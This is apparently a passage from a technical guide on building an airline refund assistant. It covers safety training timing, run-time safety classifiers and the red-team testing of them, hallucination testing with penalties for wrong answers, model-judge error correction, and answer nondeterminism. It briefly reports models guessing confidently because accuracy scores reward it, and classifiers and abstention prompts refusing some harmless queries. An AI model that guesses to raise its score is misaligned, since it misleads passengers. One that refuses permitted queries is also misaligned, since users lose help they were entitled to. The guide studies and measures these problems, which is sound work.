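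Adding the documents late in training kept most of this benefit. Models that had them throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had them only in the last 1% of training. The late addition also used only about a tenth as much synthetic text. It is much more practical, because each full training run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and a supplier can try several versions of the last 1% without repeating the rest.

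Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a bigger advantage in starting early. They inserted short first-person reflections on right and wrong into about a tenth of the training documents. (*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes a similar method.) They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the reflections throughout 500 billion tokens, and another with the same reflections only at the end. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the early version made safer choices than the late version, which did no better than a model trained without reflections. The early version's lead was about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less data and 19 points in the larger one. But the late version was at least as good at refusing harmful requests.

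The disagreement may come from the tests. Tice and colleagues wrote their training documents around the same scenarios they used for the 9% and 34% figures, so the tests may favour material the model has seen recently. Their base models also improved on scenarios with no matching documents, so this can't be the whole explanation. A supplier that mainly wants reliable refusals can probably add them late, but one that wants good judgement in unfamiliar situations has more reason to start early.

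In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved unlearning into pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then measured how much further training on medical papers each model needed to catch up with one trained on unfiltered text.

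At about 1 billion weights, the model with filtering alone caught up after 0.10 million tokens. Unlearning after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million, and suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering. As in the experiment by Sam and colleagues, starting earliest did not always produce the most durable safeguard. In a model half that size, starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining gave somewhat more resistance than starting at the beginning, but did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

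All the models in *DETER* eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest one had trained on. These figures don't contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer questions.

The language models in these timing experiments had between 0.1 and 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Training is so expensive that the researchers could rarely repeat a run to see how much of a difference was due to chance. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and *DETER*, the benefits of early work grew with model size, but this trend across small models may not continue to the largest ones.

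### Screening queries and answers at run time

The evidence for run-time classifiers comes from commercial models. Sharma and colleagues tested a version of Claude on attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, none of which they had used to train the classifiers. The model refused 14% of these attempts with its safety training alone, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%.

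The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, an increase that a company under cost pressure could reasonably hesitate to pay for. They also raised the refusal rate for real queries by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic notes that this rise was not statistically significant.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced that overhead. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the query and the answer together, which was more robust but needed 50% more computing. They then added a screening classifier that uses less computing, reads everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious. The screening classifier's false alarms use some extra computing but don't lead straight to a refusal.

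Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

| System | Added computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
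|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.0089 (2 found) | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 (1 found) | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds about 1% to the model's computing. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on it without finding a method that worked on all the target questions. The final system is clearly more robust than the oldest one, but testers found only two, five and one weaknesses in the three newer systems, so the ranking of those three could easily be due to chance.

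The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% of queries to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, which implies a fall of about a third. The final rate is low either way. An airline with 1,000 queries a day would have about one refused every two days, and some of those refusals may be correct.

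These figures apply to weapons, which few passengers ask about, and Anthropic's classifiers would not block an invented refund rule. But the airline could use the same method. It could list what its assistant may say about health, such as where to pack insulin, and what it may not, such as whether to skip a dose, then generate examples and train a small classifier on them. It should write the permitted list as carefully as the forbidden one, because Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for avoiding needless refusals.

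A team that rents a closed model can't use a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activations. It can still run two ordinary classifiers in sequence. If the older system adds about 24% to compute, these two classifiers would add roughly 7%. This estimate is only a guide, because the added compute depends on the sizes of the models involved.

### Why the layers work better together

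None of these experiments compared early training with a run-time classifier on the same model, so they can't show which is better overall. They do show that each covers some of the other's gaps. Filtering the training data leaves a model without certain facts, but retrieval can supply them again. A classifier can catch the resulting answer, and the supplier can update the classifier without retraining the model.

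How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same queries as the first. Suppose two safeguards each miss 5% of harmful queries. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% will get past both, but if both miss the same queries, the second adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and an outside classifier overlapped less than those of two outside classifiers, and that the probe and classifier together blocked more attacks than the two classifiers did.

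This is a reason for the airline not to use the same model with the same instructions as both assistant and checker. It is also a reason to leave refund decisions to ordinary code, which will not make the same mistakes as a language model.

### What to ask a supplier

A small customer can't make a supplier retrain its model, but it can ask for evidence before it signs a contract and compare the answers from several suppliers. The experiments suggest these questions:

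- **What did you remove from the pretraining data or rewrite, and how did you test the result?** The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows what a supplier may disclose. The developer removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, and trained a separate model on safety before merging its behaviour into the final one. The report leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of how much they removed or how they judged its success.
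- **How safe is the model after ordinary fine-tuning?** A score from before fine-tuning says little about this, as the mathematics experiment showed. If the supplier has no figures, the airline should rerun its own safety tests after fine-tuning.
- **Which run-time classifiers will cover our product?** A supplier may screen its own chat service differently from the connection that business customers use. The airline needs to know which subjects the classifiers cover and whether published safety scores include them.
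- **How many of our harmless queries will you refuse?** An average over all traffic may not apply to an airline, whose passengers ask about carrying lithium batteries, dry ice and syringes. The airline can send a few thousand typical questions through the service and count the refusals.
- **What does our software receive when a classifier stops an answer?** With a clear signal, the assistant can hand the passenger to a member of staff. Without one, the passenger may be left with half a sentence.
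- **Will you warn us before you change the model or its classifiers?** The airline needs time to repeat its tests, and a fixed version of the model to use in the meantime.

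## Testing for hallucination and accuracy

A supplier's accuracy figures cover only its model, so an airline that builds a refund assistant on that model has to measure how often the assistant is wrong. The airline's team collects queries, has experts write the correct answers, runs the queries through the assistant and grades its responses. The hard parts are choosing the queries and deciding which kinds of answers should score well.

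### Building the test set

The test queries should resemble what passengers will ask. Before launch, the best source is usually passengers' past emails and chats with airline staff, with personal details removed. Many teams lack such records. In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, 42% of respondents reported that their test cases depended heavily on synthetic data, often from a language model. Synthetic queries tend to be tidy, such as "What is the refund window for a cancelled flight?" A real passenger may write three paragraphs about a missed wedding and never give the flight number.

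Some test queries should be unanswerable. A passenger might ask about a rule that doesn't exist, such as compensation for a broken seat screen, or ask about a delay without saying how long it was. Other queries will assume something false, such as that the airline accepts claims for 90 days. If the test set contains only answerable queries, a product that never declines to answer can get full marks.

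An expert on the refund policy then writes a reference answer to each query before seeing the assistant's answer, and notes the clause that supports it. The reference should allow for different wordings. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that exact-match grading marks a valid answer wrong if it is missing from the list of accepted answers. A second expert should independently answer a sample of the queries. If the two experts disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and the airline should clarify it before attributing the error to the assistant.

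The grader marks each output as correct, wrong or abstained. An answer that gives the right deadline but invents a form to fill in is wrong, because the passenger will look for the form. The team should report answerable and unanswerable queries separately, since abstaining is correct when a query is unanswerable but unhelpful when it is answerable. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a small test in which instructions to abstain stopped two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from answering without evidence. The instructions also made both models decline 10% of the queries they could have answered.

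The team also needs to set some queries aside while it adjusts the prompt, because a prompt tuned until it passes 50 particular queries may still fail on new ones.

### Checking the page and checking the facts

The grader has to compare each answer with the page the assistant retrieved and, separately, with the expert's reference, because an answer can accurately reflect the page and still be wrong if the page is outdated.

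The two results help locate the fault. If an answer matches the page but not the reference, the page needs correcting. If it matches the reference but no page supports it, the model has answered from memory and may keep giving the same answer after the policy changes. If it matches neither, the team can rerun the query with the right page supplied by hand. A correct answer then suggests that the search was at fault, and a wrong one suggests that the model was.

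Some theoretical work on hallucination measures only whether source documents support a model's statements. *Innovation* (2026) examines a mathematical framework that defines a fact as any statement in the body of documents behind the training data. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so it can repeat Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating.

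### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for confident errors. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument starts with pretraining. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so anyone can use it to sort statements into valid and invalid by setting a cut-off. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

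error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in its training data, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that is missing from its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no mistakes. A refund deadline is just as arbitrary, since nothing else about an airline implies 30 days rather than 45, and this is a good reason to give the model the page.

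Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring methods reward guessing instead. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth offered partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favour models that guess.

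*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better, although it made almost four times as many errors. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

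### Setting the penalty

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the team sets that fraction equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

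*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

The choice of penalty can change which product ranks higher. Two hypothetical versions of the refund assistant receive the same 400 answerable queries. The first hands doubtful cases to staff, and the second always answers.

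| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 3 | Points, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over when in doubt | 352 | 12 | 36 | 88% | 340 | 316 | 244 |
| Always answers | 368 | 32 | 0 | 92% | 336 | 272 | 80 |

Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical for a public benchmark to base the penalty on real harm, because harm depends on the application and the users. The airline knows both, so it can base the penalty on harm. If a right answer saves $4 of staff time compared with a handover, and a wrong one costs an average of $36 in disputed refunds and complaints, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 9 times the reward for a right one. The assistant should then hand over a query when its confidence is below 90%.

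### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question stated no scoring rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

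When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty above zero. Abstaining can't help when errors carry no penalty, so at zero each model instead chose the better of its two answers. This also helped all four models, but it is a different safeguard.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. Stating the penalty evidently isn't enough, because a model also has to judge its own chances of being right and act on that judgement. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured this in Gemma 27B. Without a stated threshold, the model answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it weighted its own confidence only about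 two-thirds as heavily as the threshold.

An airline that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" in its system prompt can't assume that 90% of the answers will be right. It can check by running the test set at several thresholds and comparing each threshold with the share of the answers the model gives that are correct. *I-CALM* (2026) studies the version of this idea that suits the airline best, in which the prompt states the payoffs and the model stays unchanged.

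Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that a test stating a confidence threshold is unlike ordinary use, because real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The objection matters less for a product, since the airline can state the threshold in the system prompt sent with every query. Even with retrieval, a score that doesn't penalize errors rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

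### How much 400 queries can show

The cautious version of the assistant gave 12 wrong answers to 400 queries, an error rate of 3%. (Among the 364 queries it answered, the rate is 3.3%, so a report should say which figure it gives.) Another 400 queries would probably give a slightly different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* queries, its ends are

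[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If passengers send 1,000 refund queries a day, that means between 17 and 52 wrong answers daily. A team whose launch condition was an error rate below 4% has not shown that the product meets it, although 3% looks like a pass.

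A perfect score also leaves room for errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of no mistakes in 300 queries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no errors in 300 queries is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or ten wrong answers a day. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of queries approximates the corresponding limit. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution that the absence of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

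These calculations assume that the team drew the queries independently of one another, from the kind of use it wants to predict. Four hundred rewordings of 20 questions contain much less information than 400 separate questions. The interval also does not show whether a query that passed once would pass again.

### Letting a model grade the answers

Experts can read 400 answers but are unlikely to read 5,000 after every change to the prompt, so many teams use a model judge instead. The judge receives the query, the reference answer and the assistant's answer, which it marks as right or wrong. Judges have known biases. Kalai and colleagues note that judges sometimes pass long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics. When comparing two answers, judges can also favour the one presented first or the one closer to their own style. In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, about two-thirds of respondents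 reported that model-based evaluations were unreliable and often needed several attempts.

The team can correct for a judge's errors if it knows how often they happen. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The judge's flags include the wrong answers it catches and the right answers it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

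Rearranging this gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 and flags 6% of the assistant's answers, the true error rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%. In a batch of 5,000 answers, about 195 would be wrong, and the judge would catch 156 of them. It would also flag about 144 correct answers, so nearly half of its 300 flags would be false alarms. The formula works only for a judge that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

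The raw score can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The resulting score is too high if the product's true accuracy is below 75%, and too low if it is above.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. This calibration set adds uncertainty, which can be large when errors are rare. If the 0.80 came from 100 wrong answers and the 0.97 from 200 right ones, the formula Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 6.6%. That is wider than the interval from 400 answers graded by hand, even though the judge graded 5,000.

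Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Because nearly all the answers are right, a small change in the false alarm rate greatly changes the estimated error rate. If the true specificity were 0.95, the same 6% flagged rate would imply an error rate of only 1.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label. For the refund assistant, most of the extra labels should go to right answers. The judge is also useful without any correction, because someone who reads the 300 flagged answers will find about 156 real faults to fix. Checking a sample of the passed answers will show roughly how many faults the judge misses.

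*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 already labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and had to assume that it was equally accurate across them.

That assumption can fail badly when a team compares two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge's score was its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. In the worst case, using the same calibration to correct the results for both models gave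 high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. An airline considering replacing its model therefore needs hand-labelled answers from both the old model and the new one.

### Published hallucination rates

Suppliers and independent testers publish many hallucination figures, which measure different things. The most recent figures here come from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which covers AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult knowledge questions. For older models, three secondary sources summarise the developers' own results: *Honesty & Hallucinations* for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, and Claimer's *Public evidence library* for GPT-5.5 Instant.

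| Model and test | What the figure counts | Result | Why the airline's rate may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience | Questions answered correctly | 79% | Passengers ask about one company's rules |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 4% | The rate leaves out the questions the model got right |
| Claude Mythos Preview, facts in several languages | Wrong answers; "unsure" answers | 12.1%; 55.2% | Few airlines could hand over half their queries |
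| Claude Mythos Preview, false premises | Honest rejections of the premise | 80.0% | Most passengers' premises are true |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, prompts like those in ChatGPT | False claims; answers with a major error | 0.8%; 5.8% | The prompts cover every subject |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, prompts on medicine, law and finance | Fall in false claims since GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% | A relative fall gives no error rate |
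| GPT-5.5 Instant, conversations that users had flagged | Fall in inaccurate claims | 37.3% | The same, and these were known failures |

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and declines nearly all the others could have a rate of 8% but be of little use. Another that gets 79% right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest would have a rate of 50%, although it would answer only about 10% of all the questions wrongly. This helps explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%, and why an even smaller one led an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis with 1%.

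The benchmark also has a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. This penalty of 1 suits products for which 50% confidence is good enough. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44. Models now answer more questions correctly, decline more often when they would otherwise be wrong, or both, but the score doesn't measure how often the airline's own assistant will misstate a refund rule.

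The two figures for GPT-5.2 differ because one is a rate per claim and the other is a rate per answer. An answer with seven claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being false, has about a 5.5% chance of containing at least one false claim. A passenger can lose money over a single false claim, so the airline should use the rate per answer.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) notes a disclaimer on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: the scores are the highest the model achieved at any effort level. Effort is the amount of computing the model spends on an answer, so a company that runs it at low effort to save money may get worse results. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the model's system card does not always explain its evaluations properly, and pointed to its internal hallucination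 benchmark.

Even a well-documented error rate may overstate or understate the errors a particular product will make. Giving the model the right page should reduce errors, while long complaints that involve several rules may increase them. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) similarly argues that AI companies' tests don't measure what matters in newsrooms. Published rates can help the airline decide which models to try, but it has to choose among them using its own test set.

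### How a product's own test can mislead

A test set with too many easy queries makes the product look safer than it is. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of simple queries wrong and 21% of complicated ones. If a tenth of the test queries are complicated, the overall error rate is 3%. If three-tenths of live queries are complicated, the live rate is 7%, well outside the 95% interval from the test. About half of the respondents in the survey by Nahar and colleagues reported a large gap between test results and live measurements. The airline can reduce this error by reporting a separate rate for each type of query. Once it has seen the live mix, it can weight those rates to match without rerunning the test.

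Graders' standards can also shift while they work. A grader may pass the first 200 answers and then notice that several don't mention the approval needed for refunds above $500. If the grader starts marking that omission as wrong, the second 200 answers will look worse even if they are no worse than the first. The team can grade 50 answers as a trial, settle the rules and then grade everything from the beginning, without telling the graders which version of the product wrote each answer. Changing standards affect published results too. Anthropic made its false-premise test harder before testing Mythos Preview, so *Honesty & Hallucinations* warns against comparing the 80.0% with figures from earlier system cards.

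Reference answers can go out of date. If an airline extends its refund window from 30 days to 45 and nobody updates the test set, an assistant that correctly says 45 days will fail the test, and one that still says 30 will pass. A team that trusts the score might then put the old rule back into the assistant, thinking this fixes an error. If the team records the policy clause and its date beside each reference answer, whoever edits the clause can easily find and update every answer that depends on it.

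## Testing whether repeated queries get the same answer

A test that runs each query once can't show whether the assistant would give the same answer again. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and refuses it twice. A single test run would record a pass or a failure depending on luck. In live use, two passengers with the same claim could get different results. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues warn in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) that many countries treat different answers to identical customer questions as deception or discrimination, which may entitle customers to compensation.

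### What has to stay the same

"The same answer" can mean the same words, the same meaning or the same decision, and few products need all of them.

| What should stay the same | How to check it | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording | Compare the texts character by character | Output that other software reads, and debugging |
| The meaning | Have a person or a model judge compare the answers | An assistant that explains refund rules |
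| The decision | Compare the recorded outcome and the sum | An assistant that pays or refuses refunds |
| The decision when customers word the query differently | Send the same facts in several wordings | Any product open to the public |
| The decision weeks later, or after a model update | Rerun saved queries and compare | Claims and appeals that take months |

Exact match, the share of runs that return identical text, is the easiest measure to compute, but it counts every harmless rewording as a failure. Measures of word overlap can miss a change in meaning. "You can claim within 30 days of your flight" and the same sentence with "60" in place of "30" share eight of their ten distinct words, so they score 0.8 for similarity although they state different rules. For a refund assistant, the team should compare the decision and the amount first, then any deadline or condition in the explanation,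 and let the rest of the wording vary.

### Why answers change

The most familiar cause of differing answers is random sampling. The software picks each next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much it favours the likelier ones. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the likeliest token.

Lowering the temperature greatly reduces the variation between answers but doesn't remove it. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent prompts to GPT-4o-mini 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. At zero, the number of different texts was still 24% of the number of runs, or about five to seven per prompt. It rose to 57% when Nicholson also swapped in synonyms and rephrased the prompts. These figures cover one older commercial model and count differences in wording, not how often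 the meaning changed. Teams that use reasoning models may not be able to lower the temperature, because suppliers usually don't let customers set it.

Sometimes the query is the same but the rest of the input differs. Someone may have edited the refund page, the search may have returned another passage, or the system prompt may contain the current date. If the airline saves the full input with each answer, it can check for these differences before blaming the model.

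The supplier can also change the model, its classifiers or its servers. Rerunning saved queries can reveal this even if the supplier doesn't announce it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that compared outputs to detect when a provider had substituted a cheaper model. The team needs several runs from before the change. If the assistant approved a claim in all five runs in March and in none of five in April, something has probably changed, but a fall from four approvals to three could easily be chance.

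### Why variation survives at temperature zero

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010.

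A server adds numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. To save time, it processes several customers' requests together in a batch. Small programs on the chip, called kernels, divide up the work in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone in the batch, a kernel may give half of it to each of two processors and combine the results. When the batch has four rows, the kernel gives each processor whole rows, and the processor adds each row from left to right.

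Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues against a different explanation that engineers often gave, that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. In a test in the article, a graphics chip repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result each time. A server that received an identical set of requests would therefore return identical answers. But a passenger's request arrives alongside other customers' requests, which neither the passenger nor the airline controls.

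Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they began to differ, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference was harmless. But the model generates each word based on the earlier ones, so a small difference can lead to others.

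In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern with a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they usually had few matching tokens in a row. The comparison went position by position, so one extra word could misalign two otherwise similar answers.

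Rounding matters most when the model is nearly undecided. If only two tokens are plausible, the probability of one of them is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*d*)

where *d* is its lead in the model's internal scores. A small change in *d* changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so the same rounding error shifts an even choice 25 times as far as a nearly certain one. Fu and colleagues measured this by running each prompt 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar across four models and four types of chip.

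At temperature zero, the model's choice of token changes only if rounding reverses the order of the two leading tokens. Answering "approve" or "refuse" requires one such choice, while writing a 300-word explanation requires hundreds. Short answers are therefore less likely to vary, but the answer can still change between runs for a claim on which the model is almost evenly split.

### Making the calculation repeatable

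The remedy in *Defeating Nondeterminism* is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the usual software handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 with a better kernel for one part of the calculation.

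Later versions reduced the slowdown, though it remains substantial. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, was 34% slower on average in its repeatable mode, compared with about 62% for the improved version from Thinking Machines, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang also lets customers attach a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, to each request, which makes answers repeatable even above temperature zero.

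Batch-invariant computation slows every request in the batch, even if only one customer needs repeatability. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second while handling 11 ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recalculates a few dozen at a time in a batch of fixed size. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and regenerates the rest. Only requests that need repeatability go through this check, and LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second in the same test.

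Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the batches instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches padded to a fixed size with dummy entries. It processed between 15% and 324% more text per second than batch-invariant software. The dummy entries waste computing when few requests are active, and with only one request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant version when the batch size exceeded 64. CoRun therefore suits a team running thousands of test queries better than an airline's chatbot during quiet hours.

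All these guarantees have limits. CoRun's guarantee covers only one combination of model, hardware, software and number format. *Vosti* (2026) adds that repeatable kernels don't help if the software that schedules requests feeds them different input. An airline that runs its own open model can try the option described in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, which vLLM's developers have validated for specific models. A team that rents a closed model has to ask whether the supplier offers anything similar.

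Repeatable calculation is most useful for testing, because any change in an answer must then come from something the team or the supplier changed. It does much less for fairness between passengers, because two people rarely describe a claim in exactly the same words. A batch-invariant server can still give different answers to different wordings, and it will repeat a wrong answer exactly when the wording is the same.

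### Measuring repeatability

Rabanser and colleagues' score for a task with success rate *p*, (2*p* − 1)², comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = 1 − 4*p* + 4*p*² = (2*p* − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the average of this score over all tasks. The chance that two runs of a task both succeed or both fail is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals half of 1 + (2*p* − 1)². A score of 0.64 therefore means that two runs of the same task have the same result 82% of the time.

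The other main measure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. For a task with success rate *p*, this is *p* to the power *k*, and the product's score is again the average over tasks. The table compares two products with the same accuracy.

| | 90% of queries always succeed, 10% always fail | Every query succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
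| Two runs have the same result | 100% | 82% |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 0.90 | 0.99999 |

The last row shows why a team should be careful with demonstrations. A developer who can retry a query up to five times will almost always get the second product to work, but a passenger who asks five questions has a 41% chance of at least one failure.

Neither outcome consistency nor pass^k is enough alone. A product that fails every task has perfect outcome consistency and a pass^k of zero, but a low pass^k could come from either poor accuracy or unstable results. Both measures record only success or failure, so the airline should also compare the decisions and the sums paid across repeated queries.

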